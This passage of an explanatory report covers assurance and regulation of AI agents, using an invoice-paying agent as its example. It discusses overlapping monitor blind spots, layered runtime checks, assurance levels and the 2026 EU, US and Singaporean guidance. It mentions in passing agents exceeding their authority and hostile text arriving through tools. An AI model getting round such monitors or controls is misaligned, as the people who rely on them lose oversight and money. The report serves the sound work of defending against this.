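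When two monitors look for the same fault, only one of them has to catch it. If each misses 5% of bad payments, only 0.25% get past both when their errors are independent, but up to 5% do when they share a blind spot. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues describe the general problem, in which one hidden cause determines two events of probability r, so they occur together with probability r instead of r².

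Suppose the feed of supplier changes is down one day in 20, and both monitors miss every bad payment that day and none on other days. Each misses about 5% overall, but the second monitor catches nothing that the first misses. The company can measure this overlap by giving both monitors the same 400 planted bad payments. About one should get past both monitors if their errors are independent, and about 20 if their errors overlap completely. Some of these tests have to run with the feed switched off, because neither monitor misses anything when it is working.

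### Whether one layer of checks can be enough

Bensalem and colleagues argue that no single layer of checks can make an agent safe, however well engineers build it. Their argument depends on when the necessary information becomes available:

1. Before the agent observes its surroundings, a check can establish whether the user may make the request and whether the plan follows policy.
2. After the agent observes them, a check can establish whether conditions are inside the ODD.
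3. While the agent acts, a check can establish whether the action itself stays safe.

In Bensalem and colleagues' care robot example, two runs can have the same plan even though a room is open in one and closed in the other. A check based only on the plan must give both runs the same result, so it is wrong about one of them. Two runs can also begin in the same conditions and differ only because a resident later steps into the robot's path. The researchers conclude that safe operation requires at least three layers, each certified separately.

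The point about timing also applies to business software, where a check on Monday cannot account for a supplier that purchasing removes on Tuesday. The claim about the number of layers is less convincing. One program could run checks at all three moments, but Bensalem and colleagues would call this three layers with hidden boundaries, so their claim is partly a matter of definition and hard to disprove. Visible boundaries are still useful in practice, because the company can test each check and measure its failure rate separately.

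They argue for a separate first layer because physical actions are irreversible. If the policy check waits until the robot has observed its surroundings, the robot may already have done something it was not allowed to do. The invoice agent observes its surroundings by reading records, which moves no money. The enforcement point can check policy and current conditions together just before a payment, so two stages seem enough here. An agent that can read salaries would need the earlier check, because reading them may itself cause harm.

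The third layer, which Bensalem and colleagues designed for robots, fits business software least well. It runs many times a second and can correct a movement to the nearest safe one, for instance by reducing the force of the robot's arm. Nobody can adjust a payment after releasing it, and reducing a €7,400 payment to the nearest permitted amount, €5,000, would make it wrong. The equivalent for the invoice agent is a set of discrete controls that reserve money under the cap, monitor the sequence of payments and recover interrupted ones. An agent that installs new code on 1,000 servers over an hour is closer to the robot, since software can monitor the error rate and reverse the installation partway through.

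Bensalem and colleagues cite a benchmark in which none of 16 agents scored above 60% for safety, which they describe as consistent with their argument but not proof of it. The benchmark does not compare two layers with three, so it does not show how many layers an agent needs. More layers also would not help with a fact that none of them checks, such as whether the paper merchant delivered the paper.

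### Three levels of assurance

How much a test result is worth to a bank or a regulator depends on who ran the test. Hsu and colleagues therefore grade the evidence behind a Profile:

| Level | How the evidence arises | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| 1, Asserted | The company compiles its documents and settings but runs no tests | What the company believes it has deployed |
| 2, Validated | The company tests the agent in its own environment | No critical control failed under the tested conditions |
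| 3, Verified | A qualified independent assessor runs the tests there | The same, without relying on the company's own testing |

A separate flag shows that an independent assessor has also run the agent in a shared environment with hidden, changing scenarios. This lets buyers compare agents from different firms. The flag does not raise the level, because the shared environment differs from the one where the agent works.

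Each of the four parts of the scope gets its own level, and the lowest becomes the headline level. Suppose an assessor has tested the invoice agent's domain and action classes, and the company has tested its handovers. Nobody has tested the caps and network rules in the control envelope. With the parts in the order tier, domain, actions and controls, the headline level is

min(2, 3, 3, 1) = 1

The rule stops the company from advertising the agent as independently verified when its payment caps exist only on paper. The Profile still shows all four levels, so a reader can see which part needs work. The levels grade only the evidence, so a Level 3 Profile may accurately describe a risky agent.

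### When an approval expires

If the invoice agent's Profile expires within a month, like those in the draft's examples, the company has to renew it about every 4,200 invoices. Ruling out a failure rate of 0.1% at each renewal would require 2,995 new runs without a failure, which is practical only if software can score them.

The Profile also contains an invalidation list, which shows which changes void the Profile, which need a partial retest and which need no retest. According to Hsu and colleagues, a Profile normally becomes void if the company expands the ODD, adds a more consequential action class, removes a critical control, changes the owner, creates new delegation paths between agents, or introduces a new model or harness that could alter the tested behaviour.

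| Change to the invoice agent | Effect on the approval | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | Void | All repeated runs, hostile text, tool failures and handovers |
| New tool that reads delivery records | Partial retest | Routine cases, plus stale data, failures and hostile text from the new tool |
| New tool that emails suppliers | Void | The whole plan, with new cases for messages |
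| Payment cap raised from €5,000 to €10,000 | Void | Boundary cases, daily total and repeated runs on larger invoices |

After a model update, the company can keep its limits and test cases, but the old clean runs no longer count. Bensalem and colleagues likewise require new estimates from fresh runs after any model change. The enforcement point has not changed, so a quick rerun of its boundary cases is enough. The company can keep the old version in service during the tests if the provider still offers it. Otherwise, the clerk has to take over until the new version passes.

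A partial retest seems reasonable for the delivery tool because it only reads, which the agent may already do, although it brings in new text that a supplier may have written. The company needs a list of prohibited actions as well as a ranking, as the email tool shows. The agent already moves money, which ranks above emailing a supplier, so the rule about more consequential actions might not apply. But the company had explicitly prohibited external messages, and permitting them changes the scope of the claim.

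Raising the cap from €5,000 to €10,000 brings invoices into the domain that the earlier tests never included, even though the company edits only one number and leaves the model alone. These larger invoices may have more lines or cover several deliveries, so 300 clean runs on smaller ones are weak evidence about them. The largest possible loss from one wrong payment also doubles. The company has to change the cap in both the enforcement point and the payment service, because otherwise the service will reject payments that the enforcement point has allowed.

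Hsu and colleagues do not specify which changes require a full evaluation, which need only limited retesting, or how many times to repeat a test, so these decisions involve judgement.

### Limitations of the Profile

Hsu and colleagues list eight limitations of their scheme. A Profile describes a deployment at one moment, so the agent can drift between tests even if the company monitors it. Tests also leave out some of the complexity of real work. The Profile has to state how the test environment differed from the real one, but reporting the differences does not remove them.

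Levels 1 and 2 rely on the company's own account, and companies and vendors have an incentive to classify their agents favourably. The draft's main remedy is to treat claims without evidence as unprofiled, and Hsu and colleagues want pilots to test whether this is enough. Level 3 requires rules on who qualifies as an independent assessor, which do not exist yet. The measures of human approval need to be calibrated in the field, and the lists of domains, actions and controls need constant maintenance. A fault in a shared platform can also undermine many Profiles at once.

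A Profile covers only operational reliability and leaves fairness, explainability, data governance, consumer compliance and the adequacy of cybersecurity to other frameworks. An invoice agent could therefore pay every invoice correctly and hold a valid Level 3 Profile while a security weakness exposed suppliers' bank details. Hsu and colleagues also say it is still an open question which of the Profile's measures best predict real incidents.

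## What law and official guidance ask of the deployer

As of December 2026, very little law applies to a company specifically because its software is an agent. General law applies too, so a company that pays a fraudster still owes the real supplier. The EU's AI Act adds binding duties for some agents, but the main duties do not apply yet. The US and Singaporean documents covered here are guidance, although a bank's examiners may ask about the same subjects.

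### The EU AI Act

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, distinguishes a provider, which develops a system and markets it or puts it into service under its own name, from a deployer, which uses the system in its work. A company that builds an agent for its own accounts department is both provider and deployer. A deployer also becomes a provider if it changes a system's purpose in a way that makes the system high-risk.

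Most of the duties that matter here apply only to high-risk systems. These are certain safety-relevant systems in regulated products, such as machinery, and systems with a use listed in the Act's Annex III. The list is based on potential harm to people's safety and rights, not on how much company money is at stake.

| Agent | High-risk? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Pays company suppliers | No | The list does not include supplier payments |
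| Deploys code to a web shop | No | The list does not include ordinary software deployment |
| Runs a safety function in an electricity network | Yes | Critical infrastructure |
| Screens job applicants | Yes | Recruitment |
| Assigns shifts based on workers' past behaviour | Yes | Management of workers |
| Assesses individuals for loans | Yes | Creditworthiness |
| Triages a bank's money-laundering alerts | Probably not | The law-enforcement entries concern public authorities and those acting for them |

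A system with a listed use can fall outside the category if it performs only a narrow procedural or preparatory task and poses no significant risk, unless it profiles people.

A company can also create a high-risk system while supervising one that is not high-risk. IMDA recommends looking for clerks with unusual approval patterns. If a company used an AI system to do this, that system would probably be high-risk, because the list of high-risk uses includes monitoring workers' performance. A simple count of approval times would probably not be an AI system.

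The duties for listed uses were due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus moved that date to 2 December 2027, and the date for systems in regulated products to 2 August 2028. The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

The Act's nearest equivalent to an ODD is the "intended purpose", the use for which the provider intends the system, including "the specific context and conditions of use". The provider specifies it in the instructions, the sales material and the technical documentation. If the instructions limit a recruitment agent to office jobs and applications in German, a deployer that uses it on applications in Polish for warehouse jobs is using it outside its intended purpose.

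The table shows which evidence from the earlier steps would help a company demonstrate that it meets each duty for a high-risk agent.

| Duty | Who has it | Useful evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the instructions for use | Deployer | The written domain, and boundary tests of the enforcement point |
| Log events automatically, and keep the logs for at least six months | Provider builds the logging; both keep the logs they control | Traces and refusals, stored where the agent cannot edit them |
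| Arrange human oversight | Provider designs it; deployer assigns competent people with authority | Catch rate for planted errors, handover times, a tested stop |
| Monitor the system in use | Deployer | Drift comparisons, reconciliation, records of stops |
| Monitor the system after sale | Provider | Failure reports from deployers, and new tests after changes |

The oversight rules require that people can interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure that halts it "in a safe state". A button that stops the model but leaves an action half-completed would probably not be enough. The people overseeing the system must also be able to stay aware of their tendency to rely on it too much, so a log full of five-second approvals is poor evidence of oversight.

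If a deployer has reason to think that using the system as instructed presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities. It must also report serious incidents. A bank that follows the internal governance rules in financial services law counts as meeting the monitoring duty.

In monitoring after sale, the provider collects and analyses data on the system's performance throughout its life, under a written plan. If a model update makes a recruitment agent reject more older applicants, one employer may have too few applicants to notice, but the provider can combine reports from many employers. A company that built its own agent has to do both the provider's and the deployer's monitoring.

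None of these high-risk duties apply to the invoice agent. If it wrote to suppliers, its provider would generally have to ensure that people dealing with it knew it was an AI system.

### What US bank guidance leaves out

US banks have long followed supervisory guidance on the risks of statistical models, such as credit scores. On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced the 2011 version. A footnote in the new text, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2), excludes generative and agentic AI models because they are "novel and rapidly evolving".

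SR 26-2 also excludes rule-based software that is not based on statistical, economic or financial theory. If a bank ran the invoice agent, the guidance would cover neither the agent nor the fixed rules in its enforcement point. It could still cover a conventional statistical model that scores invoices for fraud.

Under the same footnote, a bank's own risk management and governance practices determine the controls for excluded systems. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell concludes that agents remain subject to the expectations that apply to banks in general. SR 26-2 is not enforceable even for the models it covers, but the agencies can still act against violations of law and unsafe or unsound practices. Examiners also rely on rules about outside vendors and on consumer protection law, as CNA's *Exclusive-US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* reported in June.

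In April, the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) announced that the agencies planned to request information on banks' use of AI, including agents. The OCC has since published a framework for its own examiners. The accompanying 4 November bulletin, *Super Intelligence* (2026), uses the US government's new name for artificial intelligence.

In its AI supervisory framework, the OCC (2026) advises examiners to judge an agent by the possible consequences of its failure or misuse rather than by its technical sophistication. A simple rules-based agent that can initiate transactions may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal text. Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026) lists payment agents among the uses that may receive closer attention.

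The framework's four illustrative risk tiers are numbered in the opposite direction to the autonomy tiers of Hsu and colleagues. Tier 1, the most critical, covers systems with significant autonomy and a possible effect on customers or finances, according to Jones Day's *OCC Issues Super Intelligence Supervisory Framework* (2026). An examiner could therefore place a bank's invoice agent in Tier 1 when its Profile lists it as T3.

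The framework creates no new requirements, and banks are not expected to assess themselves against it, as Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) explains. Examiners were already asking about agents before it appeared. In October, Reuters' sources described questions from all three agencies, according to Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026). A bank that had followed the earlier steps could answer them with existing records:

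| Examiners' question | Evidence |
|---|---|
| What limits apply to the agent? | Domain table, credential settings and caps |
| How does the bank monitor and approve its actions? | Monitor records, approval logs and planted-error results |
| Can the bank trace and audit its decisions? | Traces, with the data behind each check |
| What stops it from exceeding its authority? | Refusals in boundary and fraud tests |
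| How can the bank shut it down? | A test that stops the agent in the middle of a payment |

These records also need to be current. Steptoe notes that, under the framework, validating a system once may not be enough when model updates or changed prompts can alter its behaviour. The Profile addresses this problem with an expiry date and a list of changes that void the approval.

### Security guidance and NIST's standards work

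On 1 May 2026, the US cybersecurity agency CISA published *Careful Adoption of Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI) Services* with the US National Security Agency (NSA) and agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom (CISA, 2026). The guidance is voluntary, and the NSA says organisations are "encouraged" to adopt the measures in it.

The agencies warn against giving agents broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems. A company could show that it limits access by comparing the agent's actual permissions with the approved ones. TechInformed reports that the agencies also advise organisations to start with low-risk tasks. Paying suppliers is not an obvious first task, so the company might begin with a version of the agent that only prepares payments.

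*Federal cybersecurity officials urge safeguards for agentic AI deployment*, published by Strategic Partnerships, reports that the advice on operation includes monitoring, auditing, validating outputs and always keeping a person in the loop. Traces and reconciliation records would support the first three. If keeping a person in the loop means having a clerk approve every payment, the company also needs evidence that the clerk catches errors. The law firm Reed Smith says the guidance focuses on systems of several agents with their own tools and permissions. This makes it relevant to frauds that pass through both the purchasing agent and the invoice agent.

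The agencies also advise organisations to put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment" ahead of efficiency, as quoted by the software vendor TinyFish. For the invoice agent, this favours paying invoices in a daily batch over paying each one immediately.

NIST, the US standards agency, announced an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026. Its early documents include a request for information on agent security and a concept paper on agents' identity and authorisation. NIST is using both to consult industry, and they set no requirements that a company could comply with yet. A separate NIST report, AI 800-4, covers monitoring AI systems after deployment.

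### Singapore's framework for agents

Singapore's media regulator, IMDA, launched its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI on 22 January 2026, as Baker McKenzie reports. It published the current version, 1.5, on 20 May after feedback from more than 60 companies. The framework is guidance for any organisation that deploys agents, whether it builds or buys them.

The framework distinguishes an agent's action-space (the actions its tools and permissions allow) from its autonomy (how freely it decides what to do). The invoice agent can move money but follows a fixed procedure, so more of its risk comes from its action-space than from its autonomy.

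IMDA's framework recommends giving an agent only the tools and data it needs, and having it follow a written procedure where the work allows. The organisation should be able to take a faulty agent offline, and should run risky tasks, such as executing code, in isolated environments. The framework recommends access controls over instructions in the prompt, with monitoring or human review added where a limit is less reliable.

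The organisation should also give each agent its own identity, link it to a responsible person, department or supervising agent, and record it in a central register. As a rule of thumb, users should not be able to give an agent more authority than they have themselves. If the employee who sets up the invoice agent can release only €3,000, the agent's €5,000 limit needs approval from someone more senior.

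The framework suggests human checkpoints for irreversible actions, high-stakes decisions and unusual behaviour, and wherever a user wants one. The reviewer may need to edit a plan rather than just accept or reject it, or give written reasons for a high-risk decision. In one of the framework's examples of light supervision, only payments above a set amount need approval, which is similar to the invoice agent's €5,000 boundary.

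In one case study, Dayos, which sells an agent platform, decided where to place checkpoints by scoring its internal IT requests on severity, reversibility and whether human review was feasible. Its agent handles 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. Another 30% need an engineer's approval, and the agent does not handle the remaining 10%, which include production deployments.

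The case study reports savings on software licences but no error rate. It also classes all the automated requests as fully reversible, which is doubtful for access requests because people still know what they read before their access was revoked. By the same criteria, immediate supplier payments would not qualify for full automation.

A company can use its domain table, permission settings and approval logs to show that it follows the framework, but it also needs to test the restrictions. In a case study on OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, IMDA advises organisations to attempt forbidden actions before deployment to confirm that the restrictions work. For the invoice agent, a tester could try to edit a supplier record with the agent's credential.

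### Whether any of them requires a testable domain

None of these laws and documents requires every business agent to have a stated, testable operating domain. In September, Hsu and colleagues wrote that no published standard specified how to state an agent's permissions, autonomy, context and containment in a testable form.

| Source | Status in December 2026 | Supporting text | What is missing |
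|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Binding, but high-risk duties not yet applicable | "the specific context and conditions of use" | Most business agents are not high-risk |
| SR 26-2 | Not enforceable | Agentic models are "not within the scope of this guidance" | Any rule for agents |
| OCC framework | Resource for examiners | "Defines the actions the SI system or agent is permitted to execute" | A duty on banks to state a domain |
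| CISA and NSA guidance | Voluntary | Organisations are "encouraged" to adopt its measures | A binding requirement |
| IMDA framework | Voluntary | "appropriate limits and permission policies for each agent" | A required set of operating conditions |

Among the binding texts, the AI Act comes closest to requiring an operational design domain. It requires testing high-risk systems against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the intended purpose. But the provider defines that purpose, and it can be much broader than one customer's deployment. A provider might specify "screening applications for office jobs" without mentioning a particular employer's databases, credentials or limits on the age of data.

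A standard for Oklahoma state agencies comes closer to describing a single deployment. It requires an "action authority envelope" that defines an agent's autonomy level, permitted actions, business rules, thresholds, systems, data access and escalation conditions. An authorised official approves the envelope but does not normally have to approve each action. The invoice agent's domain table and permissions would supply most of this information.

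However, the envelope's definition does not specify how precise an entry must be. An agency could enter "routine invoices" as a business rule, which is no easier to test than "normal supplier invoices".
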